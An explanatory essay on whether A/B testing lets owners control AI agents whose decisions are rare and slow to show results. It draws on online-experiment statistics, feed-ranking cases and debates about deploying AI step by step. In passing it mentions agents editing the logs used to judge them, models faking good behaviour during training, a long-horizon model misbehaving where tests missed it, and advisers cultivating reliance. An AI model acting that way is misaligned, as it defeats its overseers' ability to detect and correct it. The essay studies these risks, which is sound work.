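# Can A/B testing steer AI agents that make rare decisions with slow outcomes?

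## How online experiments let owners steer a platform

In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns users to two versions of a system and compares the average results. Companies use these tests to choose page layouts, prices, search results and the algorithms that decide what appears in a social media feed. The method is the same as in a randomised clinical trial, but a company can change the treatment with a software update and may have millions of subjects.

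A/B tests matter most for systems that nobody can judge by reading them. A modern feed-ranking algorithm contains billions of numerical weights, and its engineers cannot tell from the weights how a change will affect users. They can still run the old and new versions side by side and keep whichever does better. This lets the platform's owner (the company or person on whose behalf the system acts, and who may change or replace it) steer the system without being able to explain how it works.

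It is unclear how far this method extends to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps and act through tools such as an email account, a code repository or a purchasing system. Some agents make decisions much like those of a ranking algorithm. A customer-service agent, for example, may settle thousands of small refund requests a day. But an owner might also ask an agent to pick a supplier for a five-year contract or decide whether a company should settle a lawsuit. Such decisions are few, no two are much alike, and years may pass before anyone can tell whether the choice was good. If A/B tests are what let owners control opaque software, owners may have much less control over agents that make these decisions. How much less depends on why the tests work where they do.

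### Random assignment and the average effect

Suppose that 5% of the visitors to an online shop buy something, and that the owner has a new design for the checkout page. Launching the design and watching purchases won't reliably show whether it works, because purchases also rise before holidays and fall when a competitor cuts its prices. Comparing customers who happen to use a feature with those who don't can also mislead. Kohavi and Longbotham (2023), in *Online Controlled Experiments and A/B Tests*, give the example of Microsoft's Office 365, where users who see more error messages and suffer more crashes are less likely to cancel their subscriptions. This is because heavy users meet more errors and also have more reason to stay. A team can easily make the same mistake when it credits a feature it is proud of with keeping customers.

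Random assignment removes the problem. A program assigns each visitor to one of two groups by the equivalent of a coin flip and keeps them there on every later visit. The control group gets the old page and the treatment group gets the new one. Because the coin flip doesn't depend on who the visitors are, the two groups have nearly the same mix of heavy and light users, and a holiday or a price war during the test affects both groups alike. A company can therefore attribute a difference in outcomes to the feature under test, as Li, Jamkhande and colleagues (2022) explain in *Assign Experiment Variants at Scale in Online Controlled Experiments*. The company estimates the average effect by subtracting the control group's mean from the treatment group's. If 5.05% of the treatment group and 5.00% of the control group buy something, the estimated effect is 0.05 percentage points, or 1% in relative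 terms.

An average can hide differences between users. A new page may please most visitors but fail completely in an old browser. Subtracting one average from the other also assumes that the version one user gets does not change how other users behave. Kohavi and Longbotham list exceptions, including social networks, video calls and auctions. In an auction, a lower price for the treatment group changes what happens to the control group.

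### Telling an effect from chance

Even if the new page makes no difference, the two groups will not buy at exactly the same rate. Analysts therefore compute a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one they observed if the change had no effect. They call the result statistically significant when the p-value is below 0.05. With this threshold, about one in twenty comparisons between two identical versions will come out significant. Companies run such comparisons, called A/A tests, to check that their testing system works. A test also needs enough power, which is the probability that it will detect a real effect of a given size. The usual standard is 80%.

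The chance that a winning version is a fluke depends partly on how many of the owner's ideas are good. *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* (Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer, 2022) found that books about A/B testing and the documentation of companies that sell testing software wrongly treat a p-value of 0.05 as a 5% chance of a fluke. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are real improvements and 900 do nothing. (One in ten is roughly the success rate that the paper gives for Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix.) At 80% power, the tests pick out 80 of the 100 good ideas. With a 5% threshold, 2.5% of the ideas that do nothing will look like improvements by luck and another 2.5% will look harmful, so about 22 useless ideas also pass. About 22% of the 102 apparent winners are therefore false. At Microsoft, where about a third of ideas succeeded, the same calculation gives 6%.

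An owner can do this calculation only with a long record of earlier tests, because the success rate can't be estimated from a single test.

### How many users a test needs

The number of users that a test requires follows from a short formula, which Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, describe as a common rule of thumb in both universities and industry:

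n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

Here n is the number of users in each group, σ² is the variance of the metric (how much it varies between users), and δ is the smallest effect the owner wants to detect. The formula assumes 80% power and a 5% significance level.

The difference between two group averages fluctuates by chance, and the typical size of that fluctuation, its standard error, is SE = σ√(2/n). At the 5% level, a difference counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 SE. If the true effect is δ, the observed difference scatters around δ, and it will exceed that threshold four times out of five if δ is 0.84 SE above it. So δ = (1.96 + 0.84) SE = 2.8 SE. Substituting for SE and solving for n gives n = 2 × 2.8² × σ²/δ² = 15.68σ²/δ², and practitioners round 15.68 up to 16.

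For the online shop, each visitor either buys (1) or does not (0), and the variance of such a metric is p(1 − p), which is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. A relative improvement of 1% would lift the purchase rate from 5% to 5.05%, so δ = 0.0005. The rule then gives

n = 16 × 0.0475 / 0.0005² = 3,040,000

That is about 3 million users in each group and 6 million in all. With groups of that size the standard error is a little under 0.018 percentage points, and the effect of 0.05 points stands out at 2.8 times the noise. Because δ enters as a square, an owner who is content to detect only larger effects needs far fewer users:

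| Relative change in a 5% purchase rate | δ | Users per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0005 | 3,040,000 |
| 2% | 0.001 | 760,000 |
| 5% | 0.0025 | 121,600 |
| 10% | 0.005 | 30,400 |
| 20% | 0.01 | 7,600 |

Unfortunately, effects on mature platforms are mostly near the top of this table. Kohavi and colleagues report that at Microsoft's search engine Bing, all of a month's successful experiments together usually raised revenue by a low single-digit percentage.

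The n in the formula also counts independent units, and actions are often not independent. If a company assigns users to groups but measures purchases per session, ten sessions by one person carry less information than ten sessions by ten people. Zhou and colleagues at Apple describe a test that, by the standard formula, needed one week on 10% of daily traffic. Once they accounted for the similarity between sessions by the same user, it needed four weeks.

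Kohavi and colleagues criticize a published test that was far too small. A new landing page appeared to raise the rate of conversions (visitors doing what the site wants them to do) by 337%, with a p-value of 0.009. The control group had 82 visitors, of whom 3 converted, and the treatment group had 75, of whom 12 converted. At the control group's conversion rate, a test needs 41,642 visitors per group to detect even a 10% improvement, which would already be large. With about 80 visitors per group, the power to detect it was 3%. If a third of the site's ideas work, which is a generous assumption, a statistically significant result from a test with such low power has a 63% chance of being false. When the effect is real, the result usually exaggerates it, because in a small sample only exaggerated differences reach statistical significance. Kohavi and colleagues generally advise having at least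 thousands of users, and preferably tens of thousands, before starting.

### The steering loop

Bing tested a feature that let advertisers add extra links under an advertisement to particular pages of their sites. The team showed the new layout to a random share of users and compared them with the rest. Revenue rose, but pages loaded more slowly and measures of user engagement fell, probably because the longer advertisements pushed the search results down the page. In response, the team reduced the average number of advertisements per search to recover the space. Kohavi and Longbotham report that, with this change, the feature brought in tens of millions of dollars a year with no net harm to the user metrics.

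Almost all companies that run online experiments follow the same general procedure. Someone proposes a change. The company tries it on a small percentage of users first, in case something is badly broken, and then on more, ideally half of the users in the test. After a week or more, the team reads the metrics and either launches the change to everyone or drops it. The next proposal starts from whichever version the team kept.

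To make the decision, the company needs to have agreed on what counts as better. Kohavi and Longbotham recommend using a single number, which they call the overall evaluation criterion, that can be measured within about two weeks. For Bing, visits per user are a better choice than the number of searches, because people return to a search engine that serves them well. The number of searches can rise when the search engine gets worse, since people have to search again. Statisticians call the number of visits over two weeks a proxy metric, meaning an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome, in this case lasting loyalty.

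*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities agreed on at a workshop. They say that platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run between 10,000 and over 100,000 experiments a year, or more than 270 a day at the upper end. Experiments typically last from three days to three months, depending mostly on how often people use the service, so a travel site has to wait longer than a social network. The experts also cite a summary of practice at 13 organisations, where most experiments ran for two weeks or less. Li and colleagues describe hundreds or thousands of tests running at once, each with millions of users. This works only if a user's assignment in one test is independent of their assignment in every other.

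Owners need to run many experiments because they are bad at predicting which ideas will work. Only about a third of the ideas that Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve, and at Google about a tenth of experiments led to a change in the business, even though competent teams had thought the ideas worth building. These figures mostly concern websites and apps, and they come from people who run experiments for a living and have an interest in experiments being valued. Kohavi and Longbotham allow that other fields may do better. Still, if nine in ten proposals fail and nobody can tell beforehand which ones, a company steers its platform mostly by rejecting changes.

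Experiments are a main way for owners to control these platforms, but not the only one. According to Sigerson and colleagues, the workshop's participants agreed that launch decisions depend on experimental results and also on judgements of costs and benefits that the metrics leave out.

### Control without understanding at Instagram

Thomas Dimson was the original author of Instagram's recommender systems, according to Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Thomas Dimson* (2020). He later described how the company introduced them in an essay for Future, an online magazine of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Until 2016, Instagram showed users the posts of the accounts they followed, newest first, and the average user saw only 30% of them. Dimson's team replaced this feed for some 500 million users with one that puts the posts likely to interest each person first. Because the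 team expected controversy, it kept a small, randomly chosen group on the chronological feed for several years and compared that group with everyone else.

Dimson admits that nobody understood the models in any detail. A ranking model predicts how likely a given user is to like, share, skip or report a given post. It may use millions of input features and billions of weights, and some models retrain continuously as behaviour shifts. Dimson compares inspecting the weights to studying brain cells one at a time in the hope of learning psychology. Dimson also thought little of Elon Musk's proposal to publish Twitter's algorithm, because outsiders with the full code would still not know its effects. Dimson describes the engineers' own method this way: "we experiment and observe their effects."

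This is control in an ordinary sense. Someone can keep a room at 20 degrees without knowing how a boiler works if they have a thermometer and a dial, and the room warms up soon after they turn the dial. Instagram's engineers could likewise keep the better version without knowing why it did better, because they had measurements, could swap one version for another, and saw the effects soon enough to guide the next adjustment.

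They did need to decide what "better" meant, which is less clear for Instagram than for a thermostat. Dimson calls a change worth launching "net good". The new feed significantly increased how much people interacted with the app but did not significantly change how they rated their experience. Dimson reads the results as a whole as overwhelming support for ranking. A more cautious reader would say that people used Instagram more but did not report liking it more. A larger sample could not settle whether that combination is net good. Dimson says companies decide this in many ways, such as by following a fixed rule (whatever increases the number of active users is good), having one responsible person sign off, or launching whatever no other team objects to.

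Comparing users with users was also not quite enough, because what one person sees on Instagram affects what another person posts. @Scale's *Measurement and analysis of predictive feed ranking models on Instagram*, a talk about the same launch, describes workarounds that include tests that switch whole countries, tests on separate pieces of the social network, and tests that vary the treatment of authors instead of readers. These designs have far fewer independent units, since there are billions of users but only about two hundred countries.

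### Moving a metric and controlling its consequences

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, takes nearly the opposite view to Dimson's. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he argues that engineers have very little control over the effects of these systems, using Facebook as his main example.

In 2018 Facebook began to order its feed by a score for "meaningful social interactions". The company said it wanted people to see more from friends and family and less from brands and media. For each post a user might see, a model predicts the probability that the user will like it, comment on it, reshare it and so on. The scoring formula multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results, and adjusts the total for how close the user is to the person who posted. The model learns the probabilities from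 data, but Facebook's staff set the weights by hand and gave a reshare 30 times the weight of a like.

Changing the weight of a reshare can reverse the order of two posts, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a like counts 1, a reshare counts 30, and nothing else counts. A pleasant photograph with a 10% chance of a like and no chance of a reshare scores 0.10. An angry post with a 1% chance of each scores 0.01 + 0.30 = 0.31 and ranks first, even though ten times as many people would have liked the photograph. If a reshare counts 1.5 instead, the angry post scores 0.025 and ranks below the photograph.

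In 2019 Facebook realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, so in 2020 it cut the weight of a reshare to 1.5. But it kept the weight of a comment high, and divisive posts reliably attract comments. Narayanan suspects that the fix backfired just as the original change had, but concedes that the internal documents leaked so far do not prove it.

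Nothing in Narayanan's account suggests that Facebook's engineers were unable to promote the interactions they chose, but doing so also promoted outrage. An owner has control over a metric if it can find out which version of the platform raises the metric and deploy that version. It has control over consequences if it can bring about the results it wants in the world, including results that nobody wrote into the metric. A/B tests give an owner direct control over metrics, but control over consequences only as far as the metric tracks them, and at Facebook it seems to have tracked them badly.

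Another of Narayanan's examples is some evidence against the claim that engineers have very little control. Facebook surveyed users about which posts were "bad for the world", trained a model on the answers, and used it to push such posts down the feed. The first version suppressed objectionable content but also led people to open the app less often, so Facebook launched a weaker version. Because the company had measured both effects, it could choose between them, and it chose the one that was better for business.

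Narayanan's other argument is harder to answer. People give up a social media app for several reasons, and A/B tests detect some of them much later than others, or not at all. If the feed is dull, clicks drop within minutes. If an evening on the app leaves people feeling worse, the treatment group starts returning less often within days. People may also decide after six months that the app has done them no good. Catching this takes a six-month test, which platforms seldom run, though a year-long test at Facebook did reverse the short-run conclusion about sending more notifications. Finally, people may leave because of what they believe the platform does to democracy. No A/B test of any length can measure that damage, because it affects the treatment and control groups equally and the difference between them is zero. Comparing the two groups keeps an online shop from mistaking the effect of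 a holiday for that of a better checkout page, but it also cancels out every harm that falls on everybody.

Dimson and Narayanan can therefore both be largely right. Instagram's engineers had real control over interaction and survey answers, but neither they nor Facebook's engineers had much control over effects outside the experimental comparison. An owner who can no longer run useful tests loses that control over metrics, and any control over consequences that depended on it. The launch decisions above suggest that this is a substantial loss, even though the owner never had complete control of the system.

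### The argument about agents

The same testing loop is available in principle for agents. The owner would compare two agent versions, where a version is one fixed configuration of model, instructions and tools, by giving each a random half of the cases. For the refund requests this is an ordinary A/B test. The worry concerns decisions like the supplier contract, and it comes down to an argument with four premises:

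1. Experiments are a main means by which owners control systems that they cannot explain.
2. Experiments can do this work only under certain conditions. The stakes must be low, meaning that no single decision can make much difference to what the owner cares about. There must be many decisions, and the cases must be enough alike that results from one bear on the others. Outcomes must arrive fast. And the causes must be clear enough that the owner can tell which decision produced which result.
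3. Some of the decisions that owners will hand to agents lack one or more of these conditions.
4. For those decisions, nothing else does the same work.

The conclusion is that owners who delegate such decisions give up a main means of control and get no equivalent in return.

The premises can fail separately, with different consequences. Narayanan objects to the first. It survives if "control" means control over chosen metrics, but becomes doubtful if "control" must include the consequences that people argue about in public. Rejecting it outright is not very reassuring, because that would mean the owners of today's platforms are not in control either.

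The second premise may make the conditions sound stricter than they are, because an unmet condition could either rule out experiments or only make them harder to run. Kohavi and Longbotham observe that nobody can run a controlled experiment on whether one company should acquire another. Slowness seems to be more a matter of degree. Sigerson and colleagues mention that Airbnb's tests of pricing algorithms typically last four months, so a platform can still test decisions with slow outcomes if it is willing to wait and run fewer tests.

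Whether the third premise holds, and for how many decisions, depends on what owners delegate and on whether one counts decisions per customer or per developer. If each customer signs a type of contract once in five years, a developer whose agent version serves ten thousand customers will see it several times a day, though perhaps never twice in the same form.

The fourth premise is the most open to question. Companies bought other companies and settled lawsuits long before A/B tests existed, and they kept some control over the people who made those decisions by questioning their reasons and reviewing their judgement. Owners could also test an agent in a way no board of directors has ever been able to test a chief executive, by putting copies of it back into the same recorded situation a thousand times and seeing what they do. If these methods work well enough, owners could keep control even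 if they lost the use of A/B tests.

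## Low stakes: when it is safe to learn from averages

An online shop that tries out a worse checkout page loses a few sales and goes back to the old one. It can safely do this hundreds of times a year because each sale matters little. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a situation as low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions". In such a situation, the owner cares only about how the system behaves on average, over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and correct the system.

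Christiano had in mind a developer who keeps retraining a model on the results of its decisions. An owner who replaces one version with another after an A/B test does much the same thing in larger steps.

### How much a system can lose before someone corrects it

Suppose a system makes T decisions in sequence, and its owner could set the output of any one of them by hand. Suppose also that an aligned system, meaning one that does what its owner wants as well as a system of that ability can, makes every later decision. Then ρ (rho) is an upper limit on how much the choice of that one output can improve or worsen the results.

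Because later decisions are good by assumption, ρ measures only the damage that good decisions cannot repair. If an agent orders too many office chairs, the company can sell the surplus at a discount, losing some money and effort. But if the agent deletes the only copy of the customer records, nothing it does later will bring them back. So spending a large sum that the owner can recover may involve lower stakes than a small action that nobody can undo.

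The second quantity is the latency, k. Before the system makes a decision, the developer can train it on everything up to the decision k places earlier. If k = 1, the system learns from each decision before it makes the next. If k = 1,000, it may repeat a mistake about a thousand times before the developer corrects it. Each of those decisions can lose up to ρ, so the system can lose at most ρk before the correction.

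Christiano aims for a total result that falls short of an aligned system's by at most a fixed constant times ρk√T. Without correction, the shortfall could be as large as ρT, so learning would make the maximum shortfall grow with √T instead of T.

The square root comes from a trade-off. Take ρ = 1 and k = 1, ignore constants, and let s be the size of the adjustment that training makes after each decision. A system that starts out wrong needs about 1/s adjustments to become good and loses about 1 on each decision until then, or about 1/s in total. But each adjustment also responds to chance features of the latest case, which adds a loss of about s per decision, or sT over T decisions. The sum 1/s + sT is smallest when s = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T. As T increases, the total loss grows but the average loss per decision shrinks.

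The relative shortfall therefore depends heavily on the number of decisions. If each decision is worth about ρ, all T are worth about ρT, and with k = 1 the relative shortfall is ρ√T / ρT = 1/√T. That is 0.01% for 100 million decisions but 20% for 25, and the constants this calculation ignores could easily double the 20%.

The figure of 0.01% is too optimistic for real platforms, which don't correct their systems after every decision. If a platform makes one correction a day, treating each day's output as a single big decision is more realistic. A year then has T = 365, and the relative shortfall is about 5%. This 5% is still a pessimistic limit, since it allows for days on which every ranking is as bad as possible.

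### What the bound takes for granted

Training has to reward what the owner wants. Christiano introduced the low-stakes setting partly to isolate this problem, because when the stakes are low, finding a good objective is most of what remains to be solved. He concedes that nobody can calculate the true value of every decision, since some of the facts that determine it become known only years later. A company with a poor objective, such as Facebook's reshare weights, can keep correcting its feed and still promote outrage.

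Retraining also has to work. The proof of the √T bound covers convex problems, in which every path downhill leads to the lowest point. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, and Christiano's reasons for expecting a similar result are informal.

Finally, the system must not be able to corrupt its own training, or take resources out of human control, faster than people can correct it. This condition is hard for an agent with tools to meet. If an agent can edit the logs its owner uses to judge it, it may break the condition without ever spending more than ten dollars, because people might never correct the problem.

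In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) use Christiano's setting to sketch an argument that an AI research agent would be safe to use inside an AI company. The argument relies partly on continued training during deployment to stop the agent from becoming less honest. They point out that this fails when the stakes are high, because a few errors could do great harm before the training took effect. The developer would instead need some guarantee in advance that the agent was not faking good behaviour during training.

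### A search ranking and an acquisition

An invented company worth $2 billion shows how far apart two systems with the same owner can be. It runs a shop whose search results an algorithm ranks 10 million times a day. The worst possible ranking loses five cents of profit, and the company needs a day to notice a bad version and withdraw it. It also has an agent that buys other companies, five a year. A bad purchase can lose $100 million, and three years pass before anyone knows whether a purchase was bad. (Late outcomes are one common cause of high latency.)

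| | Search ranking | Acquisition agent |
|---|---|---|
| Most that one decision can lose (ρ) | $0.05 | $100 million |
| Decisions before correction (k) | 10 million | 15 |
| Most that the company can lose before correction (ρk) | $500,000 | $1.5 billion |
| Share of the company's value | 0.025% | 75% |

The ranking algorithm makes far more decisions than the acquisition agent before anyone can correct it, but each matters so little that even a terrible day would barely affect the company. The acquisition agent could lose most of the company's value before its owner had a single clear result to learn from. Faster feedback would help only up to a point, because one bad purchase would still cost 5% of the company even if the owner knew immediately how it would turn out.

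Low stakes per decision are not enough either. If the ranking algorithm did harm that took a year to show up, k would be 3.65 billion and the possible loss about $180 million. Narayanan describes a problem of this kind, in which users give up an app after six months.

### Experiments need low stakes too

The danger discussed so far is that a system makes mistakes before its owner can correct them. An A/B test causes some of these mistakes by design, because one of the two versions is usually worse and half of the cases get it.

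The online shop risks little by running a test. Suppose the new checkout page lowers the purchase rate from 5% to 4.95%, and 3,040,000 visitors see each page. The shop loses 1,520 purchases out of about 300,000. If a later test finds an improvement of the same size, the shop will recover the loss within another 3 million visitors. By contrast, a fair test of two acquisition agents would require letting the worse one buy companies.

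The usual precaution of starting with a few users limits the damage. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety methods, also recommends staged releases for agents, with preset criteria for going back to the old version. It recommends stricter release rules for agents with high-impact tools than for assistants that can only read, and accepts that this will delay some useful updates. For the search ranking, a first stage of 1% means 100,000 searches a day and a possible loss of $5,000. But five acquisitions are too few for a 1% stage, and going back to the old version of the agent does not undo an acquisition the new one made.

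An owner can sometimes lower the stakes by changing the decision. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also a computer scientist at Princeton, suggest making an AI system's actions reversible, so that people keep meaningful control even when much of the work is automated. A purchasing agent could sign contracts that the buyer can leave after six months, although suppliers charge more for these. An acquisition agent could start with a 10% stake. Such precautions may also change what the owner learns, because owning a tenth of a company reveals little about whether the two workforces could merge.

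Even an accurate average can mislead when a loss is irreversible. Suppose a company worth $100 million pays out all its profits, so its value stays the same. Agent version A earns $1 million on every decision. Version B earns $3 million on 99 decisions out of 100 but loses $100 million on the other, which bankrupts the company. B's average is 0.99 × 3 − 0.01 × 100 = $1.97 million, nearly twice A's. Yet a company that uses B for 100 decisions has only a 37% chance of surviving them (0.99^100). An investor with small shares in a thousand such companies might reasonably prefer B, but the owner of one company probably shouldn't, because a bankrupt company can't earn back the loss. A test in which B made 50 decisions would also have about a 60% chance of missing the disaster.

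### The dispute over learning by deployment

Owners might avoid this problem by starting an agent on small decisions and extending its powers as it proves reliable. People have long disputed whether that works for AI in general, but mostly with much larger harms in mind than a bad acquisition.

OpenAI favours learning from deployment. Its 2025 *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected a single moment at which AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view it made sense to treat each system with more caution than its abilities seemed to call for, as OpenAI did when it at first held back its language model GPT-2. OpenAI now expects a long series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. It therefore thinks that learning from the use of the current system is the way to make the next one safe, and that deployment "aids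 rather than opposes safety". It allows that the risks of some future model may outweigh its benefits, and says that it might then test the model in a secure setting or restrict it to trusted users.

This amounts to a bet that the stakes will rise slowly. If each system can do only slightly more damage than the one before, its mistakes stay tolerable and developers can learn from them about the next one. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to where the statement puts the burden of proof, complaining that it subtly tips the company towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). That rule is sensible for a checkout page, but when the stakes are high, a disaster may be the first incontrovertible evidence of danger.

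OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent case that gives the company's position some support. A few employees used a new model built to work alone for long periods, and it behaved in unwanted ways that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access. The company concluded that the experience strengthened the case for iterative deployment. This is the company's own account of its own policy, but it is hard to dispute that limited use exposed faults that testing had missed. This was safe because OpenAI had kept the stakes fairly low and the faults appeared in time.

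Narayanan and Kapoor think organisations will impose this kind of order on themselves. They argue that a system will have to perform reliably where less depends on it long before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. Nobody will give more important work to a robot that ignores traffic laws or steals because it takes literally an instruction to fetch paperclips "as quickly as possible". Their main example of slow progress is the self-driving car. Developers improved the cars through the same loop of practice and correction that produced superhuman game-playing programs, but it took more than two decades instead of a few hours because safety limited how much each round of driving could expand on the last. They expect similar limits wherever learning requires experiments on people or organisations.

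Kapoor and Narayanan restrict the argument in a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). An attacker can use AI without waiting for cautious organisations to adopt it. For such risks they rely mainly on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Resilience lowers ρ because it reduces the damage, as when a hospital with good backups loses less in an attack on its computers.

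John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, sets out the case against in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. Most engineering works by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. Wentworth argues that if this process works for AI, people will probably be safe, so anyone who wants to reduce the risk should concentrate on cases where it fails. He gives several ways it can fail even without a sudden jump in what AI can do.

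One risk is that the loop hides problems. Wentworth imagines a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, and the software fails silently. He believes training an AI system on human ratings has the same effect, since it removes the faults people notice and leaves the ones they overlook. An owner who compares agent versions by customer ratings runs this risk, because the winning version may make mistakes that are harder to spot.

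Another is that nobody knows what to look for. Suppose an AI system designs a cheap fusion generator that works exactly as promised, and nobody asks whether it is easy to turn into a bomb. User satisfaction would not reveal that danger, however many people used the generator. Leaded petrol is Wentworth's historical example of a harm that was too slow for a test to catch. It made engines run more smoothly, and a test would have needed decades of large-scale use to reveal the damage. One tank of petrol did almost no harm, so ρ was tiny, but k covered decades of driving.

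Wentworth considers the objection that large organisations hide problems from themselves all the time and that humanity has survived it. He answers that twentieth-century human abilities were not enough to wipe out the species. His disagreement with Kapoor and Narayanan therefore depends a good deal on the stakes. They expect institutions to limit the stakes of any one failure, while he worries about what happens if institutions don't.

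Neither side refutes the other. Wentworth's argument is about where to direct effort and doesn't show how likely the bad cases are. Narayanan and Kapoor describe how careful organisations behave, which is some reason to expect gradual delegation but no guarantee of it. Their argument also depends on success at small tasks predicting success at large ones. That seems plausible for a car that moves from quiet streets to busier ones, but much less so for an agent that moves from refunds to acquisitions, or for one that behaves well only while little is at stake. Narayanan and Kapoor regard that kind of deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help detect it.

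### Harm in small steps

Christiano warns that low stakes do not make AI safe. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces spread over thousands of days. An AI system could still do enormous damage there if people could not understand the pieces. This is compatible with his bound, which assumes a good objective. Training would correct the small harm in each step if the objective counted it, but training can't correct harm that people don't recognise, however often it happens.

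*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives a mathematical model of something similar. In the model, an AI adviser can only talk to a person, who at each step follows its advice with some probability and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The adviser's messages can raise that probability over time, even by recommending exactly what the person already had in mind. A check on whether each message changes the person's behaviour will miss messages of that kind.

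Oberman uses a standard result to show that limiting the adviser's influence on each step can guarantee little about the total loss. Suppose every step is worth at most 1, and each step counts γ (gamma) times as much as the one before. The total value is then at most 1/(1 − γ). If the adviser can shift what happens at each step by at most κ (kappa, a probability), the total loss is at most κ/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99, which corresponds to a horizon of about 100 steps, the total value is at most 100. If κ is 1%, the limit on the loss is 0.01/0.0001, which is also 100, so it does not rule out losing all the value.

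The length of the relationship can also change the adviser's incentives. In one of Oberman's examples, an adviser rewarded for approval gains nothing by building up reliance in sessions of 15 rounds but does gain in sessions of 16, so an owner who tested only the shorter sessions would have no warning. Oberman studied equations rather than people, and calls the rule for how reliance grows a caricature. The model shows that small steps that look harmless can add up to a large loss, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

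Kulveit and colleagues make a related claim about whole societies in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). People influence governments and companies openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also indirectly, because those institutions need their work and cooperation. If AI gradually replaces human labour and thinking, both kinds of influence may weaken, with no single step at which anyone loses control. The feedback that lets people correct mistakes would break down, so the latency would grow along with the harm. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled for some years, people might have time to notice what they were losing while they could still reverse it through their votes or purchases.

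## Few decisions: how much evidence a comparison needs

An owner who accepts the stakes and lets two agent versions make real decisions still needs enough results to draw a conclusion. The owner may want to know which version does better on average, or how likely a version is to cause a disaster. Both are hard to learn from few decisions, but for different reasons. The calculations below assume that the cases are alike and that the owner learns every result immediately, so the task is usually harder in practice.

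### Telling 60% from 50%

Suppose one version of a negotiating agent gets a good deal in 60% of cases and another in 50%. By the standards of online experiments this is an enormous gap. With success rates near 55%, the variance is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475, and the usual sample-size rule gives

n = 16 × 0.2475 / 0.1² = 396

The owner therefore needs about 400 decisions per version. The test takes 40 years if each version makes ten decisions a year, or 80 years if the company has only ten such decisions a year to split between the two.

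Solving the same rule for δ gives the smallest difference that a shorter test can reliably detect. For success rates near 50% it is about 2/√n:

| Decisions per version | Smallest difference the test reliably detects |
|---|---|
| 10 | 63 percentage points |
| 25 | 40 |
| 100 | 20 |
| 400 | 10 |
| 1,600 | 5 |
| 40,000 | 1 |

The rule is only rough for ten decisions, but a test that small can do little more than tell a very good agent from a very bad one. If one version succeeds nine times out of ten and the other three times, the p-value is about 0.02, which is evidence that the first version is better. If the true success rates are 60% and 50%, the better version will be ahead after ten decisions each only 59% of the time, tied 16% of the time and behind 25% of the time.

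A developer whose 10,000 customers each sign one contract every five years could gather 800 results in under five months. Pooling these results helps only if contracts from different customers are evidence about the same thing.

### Forty years of share prices

Investors have the same difficulty telling a skilled fund manager from a lucky one. They often judge managers by the information ratio, which is the average yearly return above the market divided by the volatility of that excess return (how much it varies from year to year). A manager who beats the market by an average of 2% a year, with a volatility of 4%, has an information ratio of 0.5, which is a good record.

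After T years, the standard error of the manager's average excess return is 4%/√T, so a true average of 2% is 0.5√T standard errors above zero. That distance reaches the significance threshold of 1.96 when T = (1.96/0.5)², or about 15 years. Even then, about half of managers with this much skill will fall short of significance by chance. For 80% power, the investor needs T = (2.8/0.5)², or about 31 years.

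A manager can shorten the 31-year wait by making more independent bets. Spreading the same total risk over 100 times as many equally good bets raises the information ratio tenfold and cuts the wait to about four months. Checking the fund every day doesn't help, because daily returns add up to the same yearly return and contain the same noise. A ranking algorithm is like a manager who makes very many bets, and an acquisition agent is like one who makes five a year.

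### When a few outcomes dominate

The figure of 400 decisions applies to outcomes that are either good or bad. Many consequential decisions have heavy-tailed outcomes, where a few extreme results account for much of the total. An agent that invests in new companies might lose its money on 99 investments out of 100 and make a fortune on the other.

Even experiments with millions of cases can give imprecise estimates. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 large randomised experiments with American retailers and brokerages, which had spent $2.8 million on the advertisements. Most reached millions of customers, but the median confidence interval for the return on investment was over 100 percentage points wide. An advertiser with an estimated return of 25% could not rule out a loss of 25% or a gain of 75%.

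In *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), an earlier version of the paper, Lewis and Rao work through a typical campaign. It costs $0.14 per person, and the retailer keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as gross profit. To earn a 25% return, the campaign must raise sales by $0.35 per person, because half of that is $0.175, a quarter more than the cost. Average sales are $7 per person, so this is a 5% increase. But most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot, which gives sales a standard deviation of $75. The sample-size rule then requires

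n = 16 × 75² / 0.35² ≈ 735,000

people in each group. If the standard deviation were $7, the same as the average, 6,400 would be enough. Lewis and Rao calculate that an experiment with 200,000 people in all would miss this quite profitable campaign 74% of the time. Telling a return of 15% from one of −5% would take more than 100 million person-weeks.

The effect is even harder to measure without random assignment. The campaign explains only about five millionths of the variation in sales, so even a tiny difference between the people who saw the advertisement and those who did not would outweigh its effect. Advertisers choose whom to target, so the differences are rarely that small.

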